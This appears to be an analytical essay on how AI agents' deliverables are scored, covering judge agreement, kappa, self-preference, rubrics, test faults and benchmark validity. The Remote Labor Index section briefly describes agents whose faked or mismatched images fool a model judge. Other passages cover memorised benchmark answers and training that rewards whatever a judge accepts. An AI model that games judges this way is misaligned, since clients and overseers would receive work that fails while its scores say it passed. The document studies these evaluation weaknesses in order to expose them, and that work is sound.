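Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving a configuration of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means a judge would prefer its work to that configuration's about 82% of the time. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru's article *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version anchored the scale to human professionals' work. That let readers see how far a model was from a professional.

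### AA-Briefcase: correctness checks and comparisons together

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, combines pairwise comparison with a rubric. It has 91 private tasks in four simulated projects: data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project lasts several weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs among messy and sometimes contradictory files. The four projects contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The deliverables include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

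Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three kinds of grading:

- **Rubric**: Did the agent follow the instructions, use the right evidence and reach the right conclusions? Each check is pass or fail.
- **Analytical quality**: Which of two submissions is more thorough, rigorous and well supported?
- **Presentation**: Which of two submissions looks more professional?

Keeping these separate makes it possible to spot work that looks polished but is wrong. In the launch results, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analytical quality, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. These two models also looked at images of their work most often, averaging 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did. This is consistent with agents making better-looking documents when they check them, but stronger models may simply check more often and also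 make better-looking documents.

The headline figure is less informative because it merges all three into one Elo rating. The software converts the rubric results into artificial matches between pairs of models, without a judge, and combines them with the real comparisons. An agent that passes 40% of the checks on a task would presumably beat one that passes 30%, but the combined rating wouldn't show that both had done badly.

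Fable 5 had the highest overall rating at launch, but in the separate rubric results it passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, or about three out of 91. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. A company that chose Fable 5 because it ranked first would have had to correct nearly everything the model produced. Newer models may well do better.

### Better is not the same as usable

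The main argument for asking people which output they prefer is that they can judge each output as a whole. If the museum's curator likes the poster that folds into a paper boat, she can pick it without having to say beforehand that she wanted a folding poster or decide how many points the folding is worth.

A preference can also leave out things that a rubric covers. *AutoDesign* (2026) had 11 volunteers make 933 blind choices between research posters and compared their choices with scores from its own benchmark, PosterBench. It notes that the choices and scores needn't match, because PosterBench also measures things like faithfulness to the paper and coverage of its content, while the volunteers chose immediately. The quick human rankings of slide decks on PresentBench may have had the same limitation.

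A single rating can also hide differences in taste. Suppose half of the voters always prefer agent A's bold posters and the other half always prefer agent B's restrained ones. A and B will get the same rating, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. *DesignPref* (2025) found that models fitted to one designer's choices predicted that designer's later choices better than models fitted to everyone's choices combined. The agent with the highest rating may therefore not suit a client with definite tastes.

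The most important objection to ranking is that it doesn't show whether the work is good enough. If two agents both make posters with the wrong closing date, one poster can still win. Wording the question differently can help a little. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), 12 designers chose which of two sets of designs they would hand to the client. In comparisons between the paper's own system and a rival, JarvisHub, they chose the paper's system 51% of the time and JarvisHub 37%, and called a tie in the other 12%. This question comes closer to measuring usability than "which is better?", but a tie could still mean that both sets were ready to send or that neither was.

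Another remedy is to include a professional's work in the comparison. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) does this with real client briefs. In blind votes, the human designs earned a rating of 1739, behind an unreleased system called Gestalt (1931) and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (1713). Voters would therefore prefer Fable's design to the professional's about 46% of the time. This comparison is much more useful than knowing that Fable is 22 points ahead of Opus 5.5, but it doesn't show how many of the designs a client would have accepted.

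A museum comparing two design agents could ask its curator which poster is better and whether she would print it. Suppose each agent designs a poster for each of 20 events. If the curator prefers the first agent's poster 15 times, that agent leads by about 190 Elo points. But if she would print only four of the 20 winning posters, the museum still needs a designer for the other 16 events.

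## How far people and model judges agree

An agreement rate means little until it is compared with the rate expected by chance. If the museum's curator and its marketing manager pick the same poster out of two, they may both have seen what makes it work, or they may have agreed by chance, as they would half the time if each tossed a coin.

### What 71% agreement means

To measure agreement on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a score: 1 if the grader prefers the agent's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H1 and H2 are two experts' scores for the same piece of work, then:

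agreement = expected value of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two experts score 1 for agreement if they give the same verdict, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Average agreement between experts was 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, and its agreement with the experts was 65.7% on the tasks it could grade.

Suppose instead that graders chose at random, picking the agent's work 45% of the time, the professional's 45% and a tie 10%:

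| Two random verdicts | How often | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 41.5% | 1 |
| A tie and a winner | 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% | 0.5 |
| Opposite winners | 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 40.5% | 0 |

Suppose two graders each called ties 10% of the time and otherwise picked winners at random. They would give the same verdict on 41.5% of comparisons and get half credit for the 18% where only one called a tie, so their agreement would be 50.5%. A grader that called every comparison a tie, without opening any files, would score 55%, with half credit for the 90% of verdicts that pick a winner and full credit for the other 10%. The automated grader beat that by less than 11 points.

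*Cohen's kappa* (κ) puts such figures on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With a chance baseline of 50.5%, kappa is about 0.41 for the experts and 0.31 for the automated grader. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because they considered it less suited to their three-step scale. But weighted versions of kappa exist for such scales, and this calculation is effectively one of them.

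Even 0.41 is probably too high. If graders prefer the professional's work 80% of the time, as they might with a weak model, and split the rest equally between the agent's work and ties, chance agreement rises to 75%. The experts agreed more about weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the extra agreement may be due to chance.

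The 70.8% agreement between experts is more encouraging if every comparison has a right answer. Two experts who were each right 82% of the time, made independent mistakes and never called ties would then agree in about 71% of cases. A majority of three such experts would be right more than 91% of the time, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have three people grade each result. On the same assumptions, the automated grader would be right about 74% of the time, so a five-point gap in agreement would mean an eight-point gap in accuracy.

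### Why 94.4% may not be better than 71%

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept an agent's work. But in 2025 they rejected nearly everything. If each evaluator had accepted a random 2.9% of projects, two evaluators would have disagreed on 2 × 0.029 × 0.971 = 5.6% of projects and agreed on the other 94.4%. If each had accepted 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.41. The reported figure is consistent with both cases, so it is weak evidence that evaluators would accept the same projects.

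The evaluators' comparisons of two agents are a better test of agreement, because the verdicts were less lopsided. Evaluators said which agent's work was closer to acceptable, or that the two were equally close. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In most disagreements, one evaluator picked a winner and the other called a tie. Under GDPval's formula, their agreement would be about 75%.

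People can agree and still be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked 50 comparisons and found no good work that evaluators had failed, but a sample of that size only rules out a miss rate above 5.8%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, evaluators would have wrongly failed about 14 of the 234 projects they rejected from Manus, the best agent at the time, which is more than twice the six that passed. Nothing suggests that they missed so many, but Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, which is enough time to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle fault in a floor plan.

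### A judge that worked on older models and failed on newer ones

Human grading of the Remote Labor Index is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI agent as the judge. The judge opened the tested agent's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's version.

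The team tuned the judge on four older agents: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of their work, and the team set a single threshold so that the judge accepted about the same share. It then ran the judge, with the threshold unchanged, on work by two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
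| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of nearly 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. But the judge ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings.

A little arithmetic shows how badly the judge did on individual projects. Suppose it accepted 90% of the GPT-5.5 work that people accepted, and call the share of bad work it accepted f. Then:

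0.9 × 6.25% + f × 93.75% = 17.9%

f = (17.9% − 5.6%) ÷ 93.75% ≈ 13%

Out of 240 projects, people accepted 15. The judge would have accepted 13 or 14 of those, plus about 29 of the 225 that people rejected. People had therefore rejected about two-thirds of the work that a client relying on the judge would accept.

The assumed 90% hardly matters. Even if the judge had accepted all the good work, it must also have accepted 12.4% of the bad work. For the older agents, it can't have accepted more than about 3.4% of the bad work, even if every acceptance was a mistake. The share of bad work it accepted more than tripled when the work changed, so a correction based on its error rates for the older agents wouldn't have fixed the scores.

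GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows what probably went wrong. Its picture came from an image generator and doesn't match the 3D model, but the mismatch isn't visible from the picture alone. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and compare the shapes with the picture. Operating that kind of software is one of the things agents do worst, so the model judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

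The second agent that criticised the newer agents' drafts may have made this worse, because such criticism removes only the faults a model can detect. A model judge will also miss the faults that remain.

The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring absolute ability. That seems right, though I would be careful even with the ranking, because it covers only a few models and the two newest were well ahead of the rest. An agent that faked its pictures more often could rise in the judge's ranking without producing more work that a client would accept.

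### Do judges favour their own family?

A model judge may prefer its own work or that of related models, which is called *self-preference*. Patwardhan and colleagues found signs of it on GDPval. Their grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the level of agreement among experts when it assessed work by other companies' models.

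This fits self-preference but doesn't prove it. Lower agreement shows that the grader made more mistakes on OpenAI's work, but those mistakes may not have favoured OpenAI. Work by stronger models is also harder for anyone to judge. The direct test is to count how often the grader prefers GPT-5's work when experts don't, and how often the reverse happens, then compare the balance with the same counts for an equally strong model from another company.

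Using judges from several families makes self-preference easier to detect. Chandwani and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond Binary Correctness*, did this for LH-Bench, a benchmark released in March 2026. In one part, agents turn 33 real files from the design program Figma into working web pages. Three model judges read the record of each run and rate how well the agent worked, from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
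|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.92 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 3.51 | 3.11 | 2.82 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 3.06 | 2.70 | 2.67 |

Any preference the judges have for their own company's agent is too small to decide the ranking, except perhaps between the top two. The Claude judge rated Claude Code 0.26 points above OpenAI's Codex, the GPT judge rated it 0.10 above, and the Gemini judge rated them equal. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but the margin of error on each agent's average is about 0.15 points. The GPT judge also still rated Claude Code above Codex, and the Gemini judge ranked Google's agent last.

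The GPT judge also gives the lowest scores throughout. This doesn't bias comparisons between agents when the same judges assess all of them, but it would bias comparisons of scores from different judges.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Chandwani and Gupta used the same 92 runs to compare two sets of rubrics. A language model had written the first set, with eight criteria. Experienced front-end engineers wrote the second, with four, such as whether the agent inspected the design and exported the right images before it began coding. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that treats a gap of several points as much worse than a gap of one:

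| Pair of judges | Model-written rubrics | Expert-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The expert rubrics look clearly better, but nearly all the improvement in agreement involves Gemini. Claude and GPT already agreed with each other, and the expert rubrics barely changed that. The experts also wrote half as many criteria as the model, so the gain may come partly from having fewer things to rate. A fairer test would have had the model and the experts write the same number of criteria.

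Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they are accurate or that they agree with people. A human expert made 135 side-by-side comparisons of the finished web pages. For individual runs, κ between this expert and the model judges was only 0.08 for the look of the pages and 0.06 for the way the agent had worked. This may be partly because careful work and an attractive page are different things, and because one expert's taste is a narrow standard.

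LH-Bench's other part, which covers 183 chapters of courses that agents made as videos or slides, gave similar results. A Gemini judge and human experts gave the same verdict on 52.0% of 275 comparisons. Chance would have produced about 48%, so κ was again 0.08. Both still ranked Claude Code first, with wins in 81.5% of comparisons according to people and 69.0% according to the judge. They disagreed about second place. People rated Codex and Gemini CLI equally, while the judge clearly preferred Gemini CLI, which also uses a Gemini model.

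A judge can be nearly useless on single comparisons and still identify the best agent, because its random errors, unlike its consistent ones, cancel out over hundreds of verdicts. The museum is choosing only once, between two posters, so it would get a single unreliable verdict with no averaging.

### How well models judge what they see

Other tests from 2026 found higher agreement between judges and people, though the results depend heavily on the question. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark of models that work in several media, reports that its judge and human graders agreed on 70.8% of correctness judgments, ranging from 66.5% for images to 74.4% for video. After a correction for chance similar to kappa, the overall agreement was 0.41. These two overall figures happen to match those for GDPval's experts, but judging whether an output is correct ought to be easier than judging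 which of two is better, as GDPval's experts did.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares a model judge's assessments of user experience with people's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, κ was between 0.40 and 0.48, and GPT-5.4 erred on the positive side, with a false positive rate of 43%. With the newer GPT-5.5, κ rose to 0.591, compared with an average of 0.724 between pairs of experts. Better models seem to make better judges, and the remaining gap is smaller than the LH-Bench results might suggest.

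Model judges also agree with people more when given specific questions. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which models recreate web pages from videos, tested judges with and without a list of visual details to check. Agreement with design experts was 59.3–66.7% without the list and 76.7–86.7% with it. Without the list, the judges also gave inflated scores that barely separated good pages from poor ones.

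In *AUV-Bench*, a study of taste in web design by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), three professional designers rated each of 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including colour, layout and typography. The leading models' ratings correlated with the designers' at 0.50 to 0.57 and differed from them by about a point on average.

The team then damaged some of the pages on purpose, for instance in their spacing or typography, and gave models both versions. The results for two models show how much depends on the way the question is put:

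| Model | Picked the damaged page when shown both | Gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 86.4% |

Qwen3.8-Max could usually tell which page was damaged, but it seldom changed its overall score. The damage affected only a few elements, and a person might also give both versions a 4. But a developer who used these scores to check whether a revision had damaged a page would usually get no warning. Claude Opus 5 spotted the damaged page most often, at 91.1%, but it named the right kinds of fault in exactly the right places in only 24.7% of cases. A judge can therefore prefer the right page but explain its choice wrongly, so its explanation may not be a reliable guide to repairs.

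Deng and colleagues scored model-designed pages with GPT-5.4, adjusting its ratings to match the scale the designers had used on the original pages. This is much better than using the raw ratings. But it carries the same risk as the Remote Labor Index's threshold, because the adjustment comes from one collection of pages and may not fit another with different faults.

Judges can also disagree about whether a model beats a person. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four judges chose between a model's critique of a photograph and a human's. All four ranked every leading model above two small ones, but for models below the very best, they disagreed on whether the model's critique or the human's was better. Length accounted for part of the preference for models' critiques, which fell by 6 to 19 points for every judge when the researchers limited critiques to 30–60 words.

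### One criterion at a time

A rubric is supposed to make judging easier by splitting one big question into smaller ones. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer the smaller ones. Each of its 3,486 items contains an instruction, a model's written response and a single criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. All the items are text, so the test doesn't cover the added difficulty of judging visual work such as a poster.

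The team labelled the items mainly with models. Four judges first marked each response against its whole checklist, and the team dropped every item on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered the remaining items one at a time. The items they now agreed on formed an easy set of 2,034. When they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments. The items those two agreed on formed a hard set of 1,452, and the team discarded the rest. People agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time on a sample of 160 items.

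Results on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%, were:

| Judge | Accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, did barely better than chance. The highest scores in the table are less informative. o3 has an advantage because it helped to write the labels, and people dispute about 15% of the labels, so a judge that scored 95% wouldn't necessarily be better than one that scored 85%. Both sets also contain only items the judges initially disagreed on, so accuracy on an ordinary rubric should be higher. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set.

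The way a model judge is prompted can affect its accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it judged each criterion in a separate call and explained its reasoning first, but 70.4% of the time when it judged the whole checklist at once. Leaving out the reasoning lowered its accuracy by about seven points with either method. Prompting also affects comparisons between benchmarks. When three judges marked the same responses from a whole checklist without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the range shrank from 25 points to 12.

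PresentBench, the slide benchmark, already works this way. The drawback is that a typical deck needs about 70 calls instead of one. A 12-point range is also still wide enough that a new agent could appear to beat an old one by ten points only because its judge scored more generously.

### When neither side is wrong

If two graders disagree about whether the museum's poster gives the right closing date, one of them has made a mistake, but perhaps neither is wrong if they disagree about whether the wreck should fill the page.

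Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often designers disagree about taste. Two groups of five professional designers compared posters, flyers, logos and other designs by four image models, on nine criteria. The groups' votes split like this:

| Split among five designers | Share of comparisons | Share if all five tossed coins |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% |
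| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Two designers picked at random would agree on about 58% of these comparisons, only eight points better than chance. Zhu and colleagues note that people agree about as much when they rank sushi. The designers agreed most on whether the text in the image matched the brief (about 61%) and least on colour harmony (about 55%).

The paper overstates the gap between designers and models. It reports that one designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, while six open-weight model judges match it 51–54% of the time. But each designer's own vote counts towards that majority, so even designers voting at random would match it 69% of the time. A designer compared with the other four would match their majority about 60% of the time, counting a 2–2 split as half a match. The models are still worse, but by about eight points rather than 20. A small model that the team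 trained on the designers' votes reached 61.1%, about the same as a designer.

Agreement among designers may be low because they vote carelessly, share a weak preference that their individual tastes often override, or belong to groups with different preferences. To tell these causes apart, Zhu and colleagues looked for *cycles*, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21.1% of the briefs, and a mixture of groups should produce more. The designers' votes produced cycles for 6–15% of the briefs, depending on the criterion, and the paper concludes that the designers share a weak preference.

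That result counts against random voting, but it can't rule out two camps. If three designers always favour bold posters and two always favour restrained ones, the bold camp wins every vote and there are no cycles. A better check is to compare which designers agree with each other. In each group, one designer was involved in most of the worst disagreements, which looks more like an individual outlier than a camp.

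Evaluators should report the two kinds of disagreement differently. For disagreements about facts and faults, they should settle each disputed case and then report how often the judge accepted bad work and how often it rejected good work. A majority vote is a poor way to settle these cases, because four out of five people may miss a real bug, such as the booking page losing a reservation.

When judgments depend on taste, evaluators should report how people split and who was on each side. Suppose three of the museum's staff prefer the poster filled by a picture of the wreck, and two prefer the one with tour times. Recording only that the wreck poster won leaves out the most useful information, especially if the two work at the front desk and regularly tell visitors when the tours start.

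Disagreement among people also limits how often a judge can agree with them. If people split 60–40 between two posters, a judge that has to pick one can agree with them at most 60% of the time. Whether the closing date is right has only one correct answer, so a judge that agreed with people 60% of the time on that question would be too unreliable to use. A benchmark that averages both kinds of question into one agreement figure therefore doesn't show whether its judge is reliable on either.

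## What a score does and does not show

Graders can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. If everyone at the museum prefers one poster because of its photograph, their agreement doesn't show that the poster will help visitors find the north entrance. *Validity* is how well a score supports a claim based on it. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A high score on short factual questions suggests that a model knows many facts, but not that it could write an exhibition catalogue.

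*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks to intelligence tests. Someone completes a set of number sequences, and a psychologist draws a conclusion about that person's general ability. The conclusion goes well beyond number sequences, so it needs an argument to support it. For AI agents, that argument has three parts:

- **The tasks represent the work.** This is *content validity*. A test of slide-making that contains only title slides lacks it.
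- **The score tracks the quality meant.** It should agree with other measures of that quality (*convergent validity*) and not simply follow measures of something else, such as length (*discriminant validity*).
- **The score predicts results in use.** This is *predictive validity*. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that success on agent benchmarks often has little connection with value in deployment.

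Each part can fail for each of three common claims:

| Claim | Do the tasks represent the work? | Does the score track the quality? | Does it predict results in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers correctly" | Short questions with one answer; people also ask open ones | Yes, if the stored answers are right | Knowing dates and names may not prevent errors in a long report |
| "Fixes the bug" | Real bugs, but often from a few public projects | Tests can fail good code and pass bad code | Developers may still reject the change |
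| "Makes a usable deck" | Realistic jobs, but with unusually complete instructions | Graders may reward looks over facts | Few benchmarks follow what happens to the deck |

Many benchmark designers don't address these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer.

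### Tests that failed correct code

A coding benchmark can stop measuring frontier capabilities even though a computer can run its tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

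OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered requirements that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check the fixes for three.

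Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the developers' fix when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced other fixes from small hints. In one run, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting called `edit_only` from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, though the description didn't.

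Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, so the two effects partly offset each other. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass these from the description alone, the highest possible score without remembered answers would be 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in September 2026, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these may be solvable, since OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and the model may have guessed some of the expected names from a project's conventions. Still, the roughly 13 points above 83.6% could reflect memory as much as skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, after an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors.

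OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

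Even sound tests cover only part of what a software project needs. *Maintainers*, the developers who look after a project, decide whether to merge a proposed change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Nearly all of the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the bug at all. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, whereas a human developer would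 normally revise the work after a review. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, made the maintainer's decision the standard for a whole benchmark. Maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task and write its criteria. Some criteria are *blockers*. A maintainer would refuse a change that failed one, and the change scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, add to a weighted score. A model adapts some tests to the names the agent chose, so that they aren't too narrow. The scoring software also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault.

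Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, if the reported bug also exists in similar code, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. These scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. An agent would score 45% if 60% of its changes cleared every blocker and those changes averaged 75% on the weighted criteria.

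FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench Verified to measuring whether an agent's fix is usable, but it reintroduces judgment. In one task, the agent has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same, but the maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function could separate the lines. The rule is sensible, though another maintainer might accept the code. The claim that an agent "fixes the bug" is therefore partly checkable and partly open to dispute, like the claim that it "makes a usable deck".

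### Realistic tasks without a check of truth

Benchmarks of deliverables have the advantage in content validity, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index draw mainly on real work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts rated GDPval's public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation.

These scores are weakest as evidence that the content is true. A software test runs the code, so a persuasive explanation can't make broken code pass. But a wrong sales figure in a slide deck causes no error message, so someone has to trace it to its source or repeat the calculation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model partly on office work, with an AI agent judging the finished files. The judge's mistakes matter even more in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts.

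One remedy is to score truth separately. In a slide-making task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a judge checks whether every claim and figure comes from the source documents. This check counts for 2.0 points, compared with 0.75 for layout. But it only tests whether the slides match the sources, which may themselves be wrong. If the museum's fact sheet gives the wrong closing date, a deck that copies it still gets full marks on this check.

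A benchmark's realism also doesn't show that its score adds information beyond other benchmarks' scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them based on professional or multi-step work, including GDPval-AA. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. Part of the reason is that newer models tend to be better at everything. But after Zhu adjusted for release date, the four work benchmarks still didn't form a distinct group.

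In a second test, which gave a different result, Zhu predicted each work score from the other benchmarks. Three underlying factors predicted it slightly better than one general ability did, at least with the most accurate prediction methods. The same was true of the academic benchmarks. The results suggest that one general score misses something, but not that GDPval-AA measures a separate talent for professional work. Zhu also had no data on how the models performed in actual jobs, so could not test predictive validity.

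### When polish hides errors

A *confounder* is something that affects a score and is easily mistaken for what the evaluator wants to measure. Polish is part of a slide deck's quality, but it becomes a confounder when someone takes a high overall score as evidence that the deck's figures are right.

GDPval's 2025 results show how this could happen. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did best on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' explanations and found that Claude lost most often because it hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly through bad formatting. The models' win rates also varied by file type, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025):

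| Type of output | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design influenced the graders, and that Claude lost this advantage in plain text. That is a guess, and Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work.

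Comparing the two models on the same file type avoids that problem, because both did the same tasks. Claude was eight points behind on plain text and nine ahead on spreadsheets. But Claude's spreadsheets may have been better in substance as well as looks. The models also had different tools, because OpenAI ran Claude through Claude's app to include a new file-creation feature. The results are consistent with graders rewarding polish, but don't show how much of Claude's lead came from it.

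*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people rank AI-made images higher when the faces in them are more attractive. In simulations, this bias put synthetic images above real ones. People showed less bias when asked how faithful an image was than when asked which image they preferred aesthetically. A museum comparing posters could therefore ask reviewers whether the dates are right before asking which poster they like.

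Model judges can also rate looks without noticing errors. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026), an AI agent rated flawed charts for beauty and readability. Its ratings were coherent, and it rated at least one flawed chart as highly readable and moderately attractive. Panda didn't ask the agent about correctness, so these ratings don't count as a failed fact-check, but they show that a high readability rating can't replace a fact-check.

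*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that agents can now make a thin study look as professional as a good one, which it calls "polished mediocrity". A neat manuscript used to suggest that its author had at least spent time on it, and it no longer does.

An evaluator could measure how much polish hides errors by making four versions of one deck, plain and polished, each with and without a wrong figure. Suppose graders who are asked only about accuracy miss the error 40% of the time in the plain version and 60% of the time in the polished one. Polish would then have raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points. Because the content is otherwise identical, this test would avoid the uncertainty in GDPval's file-type results.

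### What a one-shot brief leaves out

In GDPval, the agent gets a full description of the job and one attempt. Clients rarely describe a job so fully. A museum ordering a poster might forget to mention that it has two entrances, and a human designer who had visited it would ask which one to show.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded the work as before, and GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

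The test still did not let agents ask questions. An agent that asked "Which entrance?" might recover much of what it lost, and one that received comments on a draft might improve further. In a one-shot test, a complete brief therefore makes the job easier, but the lack of questions and feedback makes it harder. Which effect is larger probably depends on the job.

### DeliverBench: a project from brief to handover

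Longer projects add another difficulty because the agent has to keep earlier work up to date. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests this on 11 projects in fields such as finance, law, medicine and interior design. The researchers reconstructed the projects from real materials with 13 experts. The projects contain 150 subtasks and require 111 final files. Of the 661 input files, 64% arrive after the project has begun, and simulated clients comment on the agent's submissions.

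Later subtasks use the agent's own earlier files, and nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one. An early error can therefore spread, but the agent can also repair it. In an investigation project, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of transactions and scored 0 on that subtask. During the next subtask, it found that the file was missing, rebuilt it with 3,327 rows and finished with 84.1 out of 100, the best result on that project.

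A model judge scores each subtask, then the final package. For the package, it assesses the quality of the files, whether they agree with each other, and whether the client could accept and use the whole. Some serious faults reduce the final score to zero. Opus 5 had the best average, with 79.8 on subtasks and 65.0 on the final package. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the package than on the subtasks.

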